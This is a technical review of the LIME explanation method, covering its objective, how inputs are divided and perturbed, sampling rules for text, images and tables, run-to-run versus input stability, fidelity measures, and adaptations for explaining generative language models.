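# LIME: explaining single predictions with a local linear model, and how stable and faithful the explanations are

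## What LIME does and the ideas it rests on

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) to explain single predictions of a machine learning model. Given a model and one input, LIME returns a short list of the input's features, each with a number for how far it pushed the prediction up or down. It gets these numbers by altering the input many times, recording the model's output for each altered version, and fitting a simple linear model to the results.

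When a model predicts that a patient has the flu, the doctor who must act on the prediction wants to know which entries in the patient's record led to it. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor can compare that list with her medical knowledge. A model's accuracy on test data is a poor substitute for this check. One of their text classifiers sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy, but LIME's explanation of one prediction was based on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the Atheism class.

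LIME treats the model as a black box. It feeds the model inputs and reads the outputs, with no need for access to the model's internals. LIME is therefore model-agnostic, meaning the same procedure works on a random forest, a neural network or any other type of model.

LIME's explanations are also local, meaning that each covers one prediction, whereas a global explanation describes how a model behaves across all its inputs. A feature that matters a great deal across a dataset may play no part in a particular prediction, and the reverse also happens. LIME stays local because this makes the problem much easier. It relies on a surrogate, a simple model that imitates a complicated one. No short linear formula will imitate a large neural network everywhere, but one may come close for inputs similar to the one being explained. O'Reilly's *Introduction to local interpretable model-agnostic explanations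 (LIME)*, by the method's inventors, gives the example of the flu patient, whose highlighted symptoms may describe the model well for similar patients and badly for everyone else.

*Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016), a position paper by the same researchers, presents LIME as a combination of two older ideas. It cites work from 1996 on training readable surrogates and work from 2010 on perturbing inputs. LIME's main addition was to fit the surrogate near a single input. Earlier surrogates approximated the whole model, which made it hard for them to stay faithful to it near any one input.

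### The procedure in five steps

Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* has a small example. A decision tree, trained on 1,956 YouTube comments, gives the comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" a 0.99 probability of being spam. To find out why, LIME goes through these steps:

1. Divide. Split the instance (the input under explanation) into parts that a person can recognise. Here they are the six words and the smiley.
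2. Perturb. Switch off a random selection of parts, many times over. A mask, a list of ones and zeros, records which parts stay, and each mask produces one perturbed sample.
3. Query. Send every perturbed sample to the black-box model and record its output.
4. Weight. Give each perturbed sample a proximity weight, so that samples close to the original count for more. The chapter uses the share of words that remain; the 2016 paper uses a function that falls off exponentially with distance.
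5. Fit. Fit a linear surrogate to the recorded outputs. Its coefficients, one per part, are the explanation.

The chapter prints five of the perturbed samples:

| Perturbed sample | Mask | Spam probability | Proximity weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| For Song visit ;) | 1011001 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Christmas Song visit my ;) | 0111101 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| For visit my channel! ;) | 1001111 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| For Song visit my channel! ;) | 1011111 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
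| Christmas Song visit ;) | 0111001 | 0.17 | 0.57 |

A surrogate that starts at 0.17 and adds 0.82 if "channel!" is present reproduces all five rows. But every row keeps "visit" and the smiley, so the rows provide no evidence about the effect of either. This is one reason LIME draws far more samples. Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 in their simulated experiments. In the chapter's result, "channel!" has a coefficient of 6.18 and the other parts shown have zero. A change in probability cannot be 6.18, so that fit presumably used another scale, such as log-odds. For a harmless comment, "PSY is a good guy", the coefficients shown are all zero because no removal changed the predicted class.

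LIME applies the same steps to images. To explain why a classifier labels a photograph "tree frog", LIME divides the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, repeatedly turns random patches grey, and records the classifier's probability for "tree frog" each time. It then displays the patches with the highest positive coefficients in the linear model.

### The objective

The 2016 paper writes the general method as a single formula:

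$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\operatorname{argmin}} \; L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

"Argmin" means: of all the candidates g, take the one that makes the sum on the right smallest. The symbols stand for the following.

- ξ(x) is the explanation of the instance x.
- f is the black-box model, read as a single number such as the probability of one class. Where there are several classes, LIME explains each separately.
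- G is the family of simple models on offer, for instance all linear models or all decision trees, and g is one member of it.
- π_x is the proximity measure, which sets how much a perturbed sample counts given its distance from x.
- L is the unfaithfulness of g: how badly its outputs miss those of f, with misses near x counting most.
- Ω(g) is the complexity of g, such as the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero coefficients in a linear model.

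In the 2016 definition, π_x depends on the distance between inputs. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), the main survey of the method, describes it in words as closeness between the model's outputs, but its formula compares masks. An altered comment can therefore be a near neighbour of the original even if the model scores the two quite differently, and it has to be one for LIME to learn anything from it.

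LIME minimises the sum of L and Ω, which suggests that it trades faithfulness against simplicity. In practice, the user sets this trade-off beforehand by choosing K, the largest number of parts the explanation may include. Ω is then infinite for any surrogate with more than K non-zero coefficients and zero for the rest, so LIME only has to minimise L among the surrogates within that limit. A smaller K makes the explanation easier to read but may make it match the model less closely.

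### What the 2016 paper claimed and conceded

Ribeiro and colleagues claimed that LIME could explain any classifier or regressor in an interpretable and locally faithful way. They considered an explanation interpretable if a person can follow how it links the input to the prediction, which depends on the person. A linear model with hundreds of active features is not interpretable in this sense, even though every coefficient can be inspected. The explanation also need not use the same features as the model. A text classifier may use word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent words, while the explanation uses the words themselves.

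"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, calls an explanation locally faithful if it corresponds to how the model behaves near the instance being explained. The paper claims only local faithfulness because a completely faithful explanation would often have to be a complete description of the model. It supports this claim with simulated tests and experiments on human subjects.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin acknowledged two limits of LIME. First, the parts chosen for the explanation can't express some of a model's behaviour. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a list of present and absent patches can't convey that, because the tone runs through all of them. Second, if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the instance, there may be no faithful linear explanation. As a safeguard, they suggested estimating the surrogate's faithfulness on the perturbed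 samples and showing the estimate to the user.

How much the second limit costs in practice is easier to judge now. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, replaced the straight-line surrogate with one built from bent line segments and drew the perturbed samples close to the instance. Across five tabular datasets and three kinds of classifier, the surrogate's error was on average 64.8% lower than LIME's. But LEMON, an earlier method that samples close to the instance and keeps a linear surrogate, already cut the error by 47%. So a large part of LIME's error in these tests seems to come from where it samples, and linearity accounts for a smaller part. (The test points came from the same close-in sampling that LEMON and the new method use for fitting, which favours both over LIME.)

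The 2016 paper also claims that LIME is "fairly robust to sampling noise" because the proximity weights reduce the influence of distant samples. None of its experiments compares two explanations of the same instance from different random draws, and it leaves the question of how many samples are enough to future work.

### Fidelity and the two kinds of stability

Local fidelity is how closely the surrogate reproduces the black-box model near the instance. A common measure is R², the share of the variance in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces on the perturbed samples. An R² of 1 is a perfect match, and an R² of 0 is no better than always predicting the average output.

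Stability can mean run-to-run stability or input stability. An explanation method has run-to-run stability if its explanations of the same instance agree when they use different random samples. LIME draws its masks at random, so two runs on the same comment and model can return different coefficients. Input stability means that explanations of nearly identical instances agree, such as those for two patients whose temperatures differ by a tenth of a degree.

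Many writers use "stability" for both agreement between runs and agreement between neighbouring inputs. *ABLE* (2025), which proposes an alternative to LIME, uses the word for robustness to minor input noise and to a change of random seed. The two problems call for different responses. Disagreement between runs is always a defect of the procedure, and drawing more samples reduces it, but explanations of neighbouring inputs may be right to differ. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) sketches neighbouring instances whose explanations differ because they lie near different class boundaries, or because the classifier itself is erratic there. Smoothing away such differences would hide how the model actually behaves. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) notes that we should expect more local explanations to be less stable.

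Neither kind of stability implies fidelity. Laugel and colleagues point out that an explainer that gave every instance the same explanation, "no matter how wrong it is", would have perfect input stability. Repeated runs can also agree on an unfaithful explanation. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two parts is present and 0 otherwise. If all four combinations have equal weight, the best-fitting linear surrogate gives both parts a coefficient of zero. With enough samples, every run will return roughly that answer, even though the two parts completely determine the output and the surrogate's R² is zero.

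Measurements on real data show the same gap. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, explained a neural network's predictions on eight tabular datasets. They measured stability as the average cosine similarity between coefficient lists from different runs, where 1 means that the lists point in the same direction. For LIME with its usual linear surrogate, stability ranged from 0.980 to 0.999 across the datasets, while R² ranged from 0.243 to 0.886. On California Housing, a dataset of house prices, stability was 0.999 but R² was only 0.297. Replacing the linear surrogate with a decision tree raised R² there to 0.890 and left the explanations just as stable. Their R² gives distant samples the same weight as near ones, so it probably understates how well LIME fits close to the instance. Even so, the stability scores barely help to distinguish good fits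 from bad ones.

On Digits, a set of handwritten numerals, input stability (the average similarity between an instance's explanation and those of its two nearest neighbours) was 0.654, while the average similarity between repeated runs on one instance was 0.980.

Applied work still confuses stability with faithfulness. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), a paper on energy systems, repeats each explanation ten times and takes a stability score near 1 as a sign that the surrogate has found a local linear approximation "that works well". A high score shows only that the repeated explanations agree with each other. The paper also uses R², which measures how well the surrogate fits the model locally.

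### How widely LIME is used

Knab and colleagues counted 21,343 papers citing the 2016 paper by 21 January 2025. Citations alone don't show that a method is being used, but their survey also points to applications in healthcare, finance and manufacturing. It catalogues 48 variants and extensions and sorts the problems they aim to fix into five classes. The last column below is a tally from that catalogue, and the numbers add up to more than 48 because one variant can address several problems.

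| Class | What goes wrong | Variants addressing it |
|---|---|---|
| Locality | The perturbed samples represent the model's behaviour around the instance poorly | 11 |
| Fidelity | The surrogate does not capture what the black-box model does | 23 |
| Interpretability | Users cannot readily make sense of the explanation, or it does not suit the type of data | 13 |
| Stability | Explanations change with small changes to the input, the sampling or the model, or from run to run | 20 |
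| Efficiency | Producing an explanation takes too long | 3 |

The survey's stability class covers both run-to-run and input stability, so a variant listed there may improve only one of them. The classes also interact, because samples that miss the model's local behaviour will lower fidelity whatever surrogate LIME fits to them. The literature gives a weak basis for choosing the best repair. Knab and colleagues found no public code for about half of the variants, and many papers compare their variant only with the original LIME.

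## Dividing an input into parts that can be switched off

LIME sends the black-box model a text, photograph or table row, but gives the surrogate only the mask, which records which parts are on or off. The surrogate's coefficients can only describe what the mask records. The explanation therefore depends on what counts as a part and what replaces a part that is off, both of which are decided before LIME draws any samples. The software's defaults for both decisions differ between text, images and tables.

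### Words, image patches and value ranges

In text, the parts are usually words. Ribeiro and colleagues used a bag of words, which records the words a text contains but ignores their order. The review "not good, not bad" therefore has three parts ("not", "good" and "bad"), and the mask 011, which switches off "not", removes both copies and leaves "good, bad". DIANNA's *Source code for lime_text*, a wrapper around LIME's text explainer, has a setting that makes each occurrence of a word a separate part. The wrapper splits text at spaces and punctuation, so it treats a smiley made of punctuation marks as a gap between words. The smiley would stay in every perturbed sample and never get a coefficient.

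An image isn't already divided into units as text is into words, so an algorithm has to divide it. LIME's default is Quickshift, which groups nearby pixels of similar colour into patches called superpixels. Suppose it divides a photograph of a tree frog into five patches: head, body, leaf, branch and sky. The mask 10110 then keeps the head, leaf and branch and paints over the body and sky. In practice there are more patches, and they rarely match objects so neatly. According to the LIME library's documentation, the segmentation algorithm has its own random seed. If the user doesn't fix the seed, LIME picks one, so two runs may divide the same picture differently before any sampling starts.

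Tables need another device, because a number in a column can't simply be absent. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, describe the default. LIME cuts each numeric column into four bins at the quartiles, so that each bin holds about a quarter of the training rows. It then draws new values for every column, and a part is on if the new value falls in the same bin as the instance's own value. For a column of categories, the part is on if the category is the same. Here is an invented patient and one perturbed sample:

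| Column | Patient | Patient's own bin | Perturbed sample | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 52 | 45 to 60 | 47 | 1 |
| Temperature (°C) | 38.6 | above 37.8 | 36.9 | 0 |
| Pulse | 70 | 66 to 74 | 72 | 1 |
| Smoker | no | "no" | no | 1 |

Binning makes the explanation readable, for example that a temperature above 37.8 counted towards flu. But a feature can be "on" even when its value has changed, as with the sample that is five years younger than the patient. "Off" covers the three other bins, so for a patient of 52 a zero doesn't show whether the sampled age was lower or higher.

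Binning also limits how faithful an explanation of tabular data can be. In text and images, once the parts and replacement values are fixed, a mask determines the perturbed sample completely. In a table, many different rows share one mask, and the surrogate has to predict the same output for all of them. If the model responds to differences within a bin, the surrogate cannot reproduce that response, whatever its coefficients.

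Tabular LIME needs somewhat more than access to the model, because it takes the bin edges from training data or from summary statistics that the user supplies. The library can also cut columns into ten bins or place the edges by an entropy criterion. Garreau and von Luxburg mention other software that handles bins differently, including localModel, which chooses them separately for each instance, and iml, which doesn't use them. Two analysts can therefore both report "the LIME explanation" of a prediction but have divided the input into different parts.

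### What the division rules out

The 2016 paper gives the example of a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro". LIME can't show that the model relies on tone, because each digit of the mask records only whether a patch is switched on. A good fit doesn't rule out this problem. Suppose LIME turns patches grey, and the model's probability for "retro" is proportional to the area that is still sepia. Every patch then gets a positive coefficient in proportion to its size, and the linear surrogate fits perfectly, with an R² of 1. The explanation highlights the largest patch, which might be the sky, and a user would conclude that the model relies on the sky. If the model instead gives "retro" a probability of 1 as long as any sepia remains, switching off one patch or ten makes no difference, and all the coefficients are close to zero.

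The same goes for any property other than the presence of a part. For example, a bag of words can't represent word order, and quartile bins can't distinguish 38 from 40 degrees if both fall in the top bin.

Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek (2021) present *LIMEcraft*, a tool that lets a user recolour, resize, rotate or move a region of an image to see how much the prediction depends on such properties. They tried it on a skin lesion classifier with seven classes and an accuracy of 64.6%. The model classified one photograph as melanocytic nevus (a common mole), at 54.79%. Changing the colour changed the prediction to a benign keratosis-like lesion, at 99.80%. Enlarging the lesion made melanoma the most probable class, at 52.86%. An ordinary LIME explanation can highlight the lesion, but it can't show that its colour or size affected the prediction. These results come from one image and a fairly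 weak classifier, so we can't infer much about other models from the size of the changes.

### How segmentation changes an image explanation

*Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) was an early comparison of LIME's patches with regions that people had marked. The researchers trained a neural network to detect malaria parasites in images of blood cells, and it reached 96.4% accuracy on test data. They took 100 images of infected cells, each with a single visible sign of infection, and kept the 85 that the network classified correctly. For each image, they compared the top-ranked patch with the hand-marked region using the Jaccard coefficient, which is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover.

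Quickshift with LIME's standard settings scored 0.52 on average. SLIC, which grows patches of similar size from a regular grid of starting points, scored 0.96, and Compact-Watershed, which also favours compact patches, scored 0.98. Most of the gap came from the settings. Schallner and colleagues had tuned the competing methods to maximise this coefficient, and when they tuned Quickshift in the same way, its score rose to 0.89. The comparison also measures agreement with people's idea of what is relevant, but a network can reach the right answer for a different reason. Still, the comparison shows that the same network and images yield visibly different explanations under different segmentations.

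Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, tested the explanations against the model. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 classes, and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms. Superpixels work poorly on pages of text because they follow colour and so break up lines and columns. As alternatives, the researchers used the boxes that text-recognition software draws around pieces of text, regular grids, and combinations of the two.

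They used four measures. Consistency is stability across runs, measured here by the average rank correlation between them, where 1 means that every run ranked the parts in the same order. R² measures the surrogate's fit. For the insertion score, they started from a masked page, restored the parts from most to least important and tracked the model's confidence, so a higher score is better. For the deletion score, they masked the most important parts first, so a lower score is better.

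| Parts | Consistency | R² | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| Plain 4×4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one part | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes, 4×4 grid for the rest | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
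| Text boxes, 30×10 grid for the rest | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

The table only partly supports Telnoff and colleagues' conclusion that parts should follow the structure of the document. The most consistent explanations came from the plain grid, whose 16 rectangles ignore where the text is. Consistency also fell steadily as they made the grid around the text boxes finer. Much of the gain in stability therefore seems to come from having fewer parts, since the same number of samples can estimate fewer coefficients more precisely. The main evidence for meaningful parts is that text boxes beat the plain grid on insertion and deletion.

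Even there, I would be careful with the insertion score, which fell from 0.764 to 0.179 when the rest of the page was added as a single extra part. With only text boxes as parts, the rest of the page probably stays visible throughout the test, which would make the model's confidence easier to restore.

The text boxes also helped expose a shortcut. Many RVL-CDIP pages carry an identification code that reveals their class, and earlier work cited in the paper found that such codes affect 25% to 50% of predictions. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 images by hand. With text boxes as parts, the code was the most important part in 15 of them. With SLIC, the code reached the top five in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. A code covers a small area, so a superpixel tends to merge it with the surrounding page. The comparison favours text boxes because it covers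 only the 15 pages on which they succeeded, leaving out any page where SLIC alone found the code. Still, an analyst using SLIC on those 10 pages would almost certainly have missed the problem.

### Hand-drawn and semantic parts

If the right parts depend on the subject, someone who knows the subject could draw them. In LIMEcraft, the user outlines a region or uploads an outline, such as a radiologist's marking of a lung lesion. The tool then uses K-means clustering to divide the inside and the outside of the outline separately into as many patches as the user wants, so no patch crosses the outline. This fixes a fault that Hryniewska and colleagues observed in ordinary LIME, which split one skin lesion into only two patches but divided the healthy skin around it into much smaller ones.

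The LIMEcraft paper tested the effect of noise on ten images of handwritten digits from MNIST. Under strong noise, LIMEcraft's explanations changed less than LIME's, and under weak noise the two were comparable. Both used the same clustering algorithm, so the difference comes from the outline of the digit that LIMEcraft was given. That outline stayed fixed as the noise grew, so part of this stability is automatic. In a separate study, 20 people used both tools on five photographs and rated LIMEcraft higher on every question, most clearly on where the patch boundaries lay. The participants disagreed on whether editing the image made a model's weaknesses easier to find, and on whether they would use the tool again.

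Hryniewska and colleagues acknowledge the main danger, which is that people don't outline what they don't expect to matter. Someone checking the document classifier would probably outline the table and the letterhead but leave the identification code in the background.

Automatic segmentation by meaning avoids some of that dependence on the user. Knab and colleagues describe DSEG-LIME, which gets its parts from Segment Anything, a large model trained to outline objects. DSEG-LIME arranges these parts in a tree, so the user can ask about a whole car or about its wheels. For music, audioLIME separates a recording into sources such as vocals, piano and drums, and switches those off. Such parts are easy to name, but they may not match the features a black-box model uses. If the model relies on a texture that runs across several objects, outlining the objects more cleanly won't reveal that.

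### What replaces a missing part

Switching a part off means replacing it with something else or closing the gap, and its coefficient reflects how much that change affects the model's output. For images, Schallner and colleagues describe filling the patch with either its own mean colour or a single chosen colour such as grey. The mean colour hardly alters a uniform patch, so if a model recognises beaches by their clear blue sky, replacing the sky with its average blue gives it a coefficient near zero. Grey would reveal the dependence, but a model may respond to grey as if it were fog or concrete. Telnoff and colleagues used black, which on a scanned page puts a solid bar where the text was. SLICE, one of the variants in the survey by Knab and colleagues, blurs the patch. The LIME library lets users set the colour through an option named "hide_color", which its documentation lists but does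 not explain.

Text has a similar problem. Deleting "not" from "not good" leaves a fluent phrase with the opposite meaning. Replacing it with a placeholder leaves a visible gap, and the placeholder may never have appeared in the model's training data. According to a comment in the code of ferret, a library for explaining text models, transformers (the type of network behind current language models) give different results depending on whether words are masked or removed. The library lets the user choose. SS-LIME, another variant in the survey, substitutes words of similar meaning. This keeps the sentence natural, but the coefficient then measures the effect of swapping a word for a similar one instead of removing it. If replacing "excellent" with "great" barely changes the output, the coefficient will be small, even though the review's praise may have decided the prediction.

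None of these replacements is neutral, and most also produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. An explanation is therefore hard to interpret unless the replacement value is reported with it.

### Explaining generated text

A generative language model adds two difficulties. Its input may be many pages long, which leaves a lot of words to switch on and off. And its output is text, but the surrogate has to predict a number.

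To handle long inputs, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, start with large parts. Their framework, MExGen, first treats paragraphs or sentences as parts, then splits only the most important ones into phrases or words, and repeats the process. Fixed pieces of the prompt, such as the label "Context:", need not be treated as parts. LIME by default draws thousands of samples however many parts there are. Their adaptation, C-LIME, limits the number of queries by tying it to the number of parts. With ten samples per part, for example, 20 sentences need 200 queries. C-LIME also switches off only a few parts at a time, which keeps the samples close to the original prompt.

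To get a number, MExGen uses what it calls a scalarizer, a function that maps the model's output to a single value. If the model reveals its probabilities, the value can be the average log probability of the original answer:

$$S(x; y^{o}, f) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p(y^{o}_{t} \mid y^{o}_{<t}, x; f)$$

Here yᵒ is the model f's answer to the unaltered prompt, ℓ is the answer's length in tokens (words or fragments of words), and x is an altered prompt. The model computes the probability of each token in yᵒ, given x and the tokens before it, without generating a new answer.

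Suppose a prompt contains the sentences "The museum opened in 1931" and "Entry is free on Sundays", and the model answers "It opened in 1931". If each word is one token and the four probabilities are 0.90, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.97, the average log probability is −0.05. Without the first sentence, the model has no source for the year, and the probability of "1931" might fall to 0.01 while the others stay the same. The average then drops to −1.20, so the first sentence gets a large coefficient. In a long answer, the same drop would be averaged over hundreds of tokens, so a sentence that supplies one crucial fact could look unimportant.

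Many commercial models return only text. For these, MExGen has the model answer each altered prompt and measures how similar the new answer is to the original, for instance with BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts by their numerical representations. Similarity can be misleading where the log probability would not be. For example, "It opened in 1950" closely resembles "It opened in 1931", although the key fact, the year, has changed.

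In experiments by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, the choice of scalarizer affected how parts were ranked. Rankings based on log probability differed clearly from those based on text similarity, though BERTScore's came closest. Explanations from log probability also held up best when evaluated with a different scalarizer, so the researchers recommend log probability wherever probabilities are available. But in a survey of 88 machine learning practitioners, significantly more people thought the BERTScore explanations were the faithful ones, though the survey measured only how faithful the explanations looked.

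They also tested whether removing the top-ranked parts, up to 20% of the tokens, changed the output. The models all predate 2025 and are small by current standards, at 306 million to 20 billion parameters. When the smallest, DistilBart, summarized news articles from the XSUM dataset, C-LIME scored 14.7 and PartitionSHAP, which divides credit among parts by a rule from game theory, scored 10.7 (higher is better). Removing one part at a time, with no surrogate, scored 14.1. On the largest model, Flan-UL2, C-LIME scored 21.3, PartitionSHAP 20.0 and removing one part at a time 18.4. Fitting a surrogate therefore helped noticeably on Flan-UL2 but only a little on DistilBart, where most of C-LIME's score may have come from choosing good parts.

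Newer work covers longer inputs and closed models. *TracLLM* (2025) looks for the passages in a long context that led to an answer. In its version of LIME, each passage is a part, and the linear model predicts the probability of the original answer given the passages that remain. The paper treats ContextCite, another attribution method, as LIME with equal proximity weights for all samples. It reports that both LIME and ContextCite perform sub-optimally on long contexts, so using larger parts is not enough to solve the problem of length.

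*RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) addresses closed models, for which regenerating an answer for every mask is expensive and noisy. It keeps the closed model's answer fixed and uses a smaller open model to compute how probable that answer is under each altered prompt. The method switches off sentences in HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, and words in a hand-labelled subset of the exam questions in MMLU. Picov and Goru report more informative explanations than removing one part at a time, with far fewer calls to the closed model. However, the coefficients describe how the smaller model connects the prompt to the answer. If the closed model reached the same answer from a different sentence, or from memory, the perturbed samples would not show it.

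*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) takes this further with a method that is not a form of LIME. It argues that tokens are too noisy a unit and links sentences of the answer to sentences of the prompt. A separately trained model scores how well the sentences fit together, and producing an explanation requires no calls to the language model. A user can ask about one sentence of a long answer, which avoids the averaging problem. But the method never tests what the language model would have done without a given sentence, which is the purpose of switching parts off.

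## Drawing the perturbed samples

An image divided into fifty patches has about a quadrillion possible masks, so LIME can only try a random selection of them. Ribeiro and colleagues gave the same rule for all types of data. The number of parts to keep is drawn first, with each number equally likely, and then the parts themselves are drawn at random. The LIME library follows this rule for text but uses different rules for images and tables. The rules differ considerably in how close the samples are to the instance, and the rule for tables can produce rows that could not occur in real data.

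### The rules for text, images and tables

For text, the library draws the number of words to remove, from one to all of them, and then picks that many at random. If a text has ten words, about a tenth of the samples lose one word, another tenth lose two, and so on up to all ten.

For images, the library independently keeps each patch with probability one half, so most samples keep about half of the picture. With fifty patches, more than 99% of samples keep between 15 and 35. Samples missing only one or two patches, which would look most like the original, almost never occur.

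Garreau and von Luxburg describe how LIME samples tabular data. For each numeric column, LIME picks one of four bins with equal probability, then draws a value from a normal distribution (a bell curve) cut off at the bin's edges. The mean and standard deviation of the curve are those of the column's training values in that bin. The outer bins end at the lowest and highest training values, so every sampled value falls within the range of the training data. For a column of categories, LIME draws each category as often as it occurs in the training data.

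The library also draws bins by how often they occur, so they are equally likely if the quartiles split the data evenly. But if more than half of all applicants have no previous loans, for example, the two lowest bin edges coincide and the library merges them. It then draws the lowest bin more than half of the time.

The LIME library's documentation describes a simpler rule, which draws each numeric value from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the whole column. The library follows this rule only when the user turns binning off. Two other options also work only without binning. One centres the distribution on the instance's own value, and the other uses Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the draws more evenly than purely random sampling. A user who asks for samples around the instance but leaves binning on will get the ordinary samples.

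To compare the rules, take an instance with ten parts, which in the case of a table means ten numeric columns. With the library's default number of samples, and leaving aside the unaltered instance that it always includes, the expected numbers are:

| Data | Samples | Average number of parts on | Samples with at least 8 parts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 5,000 | 4.5 | about 1,000 |
| Image | 1,000 | 5 | about 55 |
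| Table | 5,000 | 2.5 | about 2 |

For the table, LIME's sample contains almost no rows that resemble the instance in most columns. The proximity weights can reduce the influence of distant rows, but they can't supply the missing nearby ones. Sampling widely is still useful when the model's output is flat around the instance, because the model then gives the same output for all very close samples and the surrogate has no variation to fit.

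The instance only determines which values count as "on", through its bins, and doesn't affect which table rows LIME draws. The 52-year-old patient from the earlier example has a temperature of 38.6 and a pulse of 70. Another non-smoker, aged 59, has a temperature of 40.2 and a pulse of 67. The two patients fall into the same bin in every column, so LIME draws rows for both in the same way and assigns the same masks. Even if the model gives the first patient a 0.60 probability of flu and the second 0.95, their explanations will differ only by chance and through the one sample that is the unaltered patient.

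### Combinations that never occur

Garreau and von Luxburg's description of the rule has another consequence. LIME draws each column independently of the others, so any correlation between columns in the training data disappears from the samples. Here is how that can go wrong for an invented loan applicant:

| Column | Applicant | Bin drawn | Value drawn | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 50 | 18 to 30 | 19 | 0 |
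| Years of employment | 28 | 24 to 45 | 30 | 1 |

The resulting row describes a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment, an impossible combination of two plausible values. LIME pairs the youngest age bin with the longest employment bin in one sample out of sixteen, or about 310 times in 5,000. All of those rows are unrealistic, since even a 30-year-old with 24 years of employment would have started work at six.

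The problem is worse for the age coefficient than this share suggests. To estimate the effect of age, LIME compares rows in the applicant's age bin with rows outside it. Suppose the other bins are 18 to 30, 30 to 42 and over 55. Of the sampled rows that keep the applicant's long employment but change the age bin, a third fall in each of these. All the rows aged 18 to 30 are impossible, as are nearly all of those aged 30 to 42, so almost all the realistic rows are in the over-55 bin.

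These rows matter because training determines a model's outputs only where there are data. Elsewhere, the output depends on the kind of model. A linear model continues its straight line, and a decision tree returns the value of the leaf the row falls into. LIME fits the surrogate to these outputs along with the others.

A small example shows how much this can change. Suppose a model reads two yes-or-no columns, whether an applicant is over 40 and whether they have worked for more than 30 years, and the applicant is a "yes" on both. The model gives such applicants a score of 0.8. It gives 0.5 to people over 40 with shorter careers and 0.3 to younger people with shorter careers. Nobody under 40 has worked for more than 30 years, so the training data leave the score for that combination open. If all four combinations count equally in an ordinary least-squares fit, the coefficients are:

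| Score for the impossible combination | Coefficient of "over 40" | Coefficient of "more than 30 years" | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.81 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.86 |

The three models give identical scores for each real applicant, but their explanations differ on which column matters more. A linear surrogate fitted only to the three real rows would match their scores exactly, with coefficients of 0.2 and 0.3. Adding the impossible row makes the surrogates for the first and last models miss every real score by 0.1. R² does little to reveal these errors because it is calculated on the same four rows.

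Independent sampling has similar effects on text and images. It can remove "York" and leave "New", or keep a frog's head and paint over its body. Someone can also hide a model's bias from explanations based on unrealistic samples.

### True to the model or true to the data

Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, criticise LIME's usual sampling distribution because it ignores dependencies between features, which can make explanations inconsistent. Whether an explanation should respect those dependencies is itself in dispute. Researchers disagree over whether it should be "true to the model" or "true to the data", and much of the argument concerns Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the columns by a rule from game theory. To apply the rule, one has to decide what the model would predict if only some of the columns were known. Amoukou and Brunel give the two candidates:

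$$v_{\text{data}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\right] \qquad\qquad v_{\text{model}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\right]$$

S is the set of known columns, x_S holds the instance's values in those columns, and S̄ is the set of remaining columns. The formula on the left averages the model's output over people who have the values x_S. The formula on the right overwrites the columns in S with x_S in everyone's record, then averages the output over the altered records. If the columns are independent, both formulas give the same result.

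Suppose a lender's model outputs 1 for anyone with more than 20 years of employment and 0 for everyone else, without using age. Of all applicants, 40% have worked that long, but among 55-year-olds, 80% have. The right-hand formula sets everyone's age to 55, which changes no outputs, so the average stays at 0.4 and age gets no credit. The left-hand formula averages the outputs for real 55-year-olds, which gives 0.8, so knowing the age raises the expected output by 0.4.

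The case for being true to the model is that this model does not use age. An explanation that credits age would mislead an engineer looking for a fault, or an auditor checking whether the lender uses a forbidden column. Unrealistic rows help here. As long as age and employment rise together, nobody can tell from the outputs which of them the model uses, but a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment separates the two. Inputs after deployment may also be stranger than the training data, and then the model's behaviour on odd rows has practical consequences.

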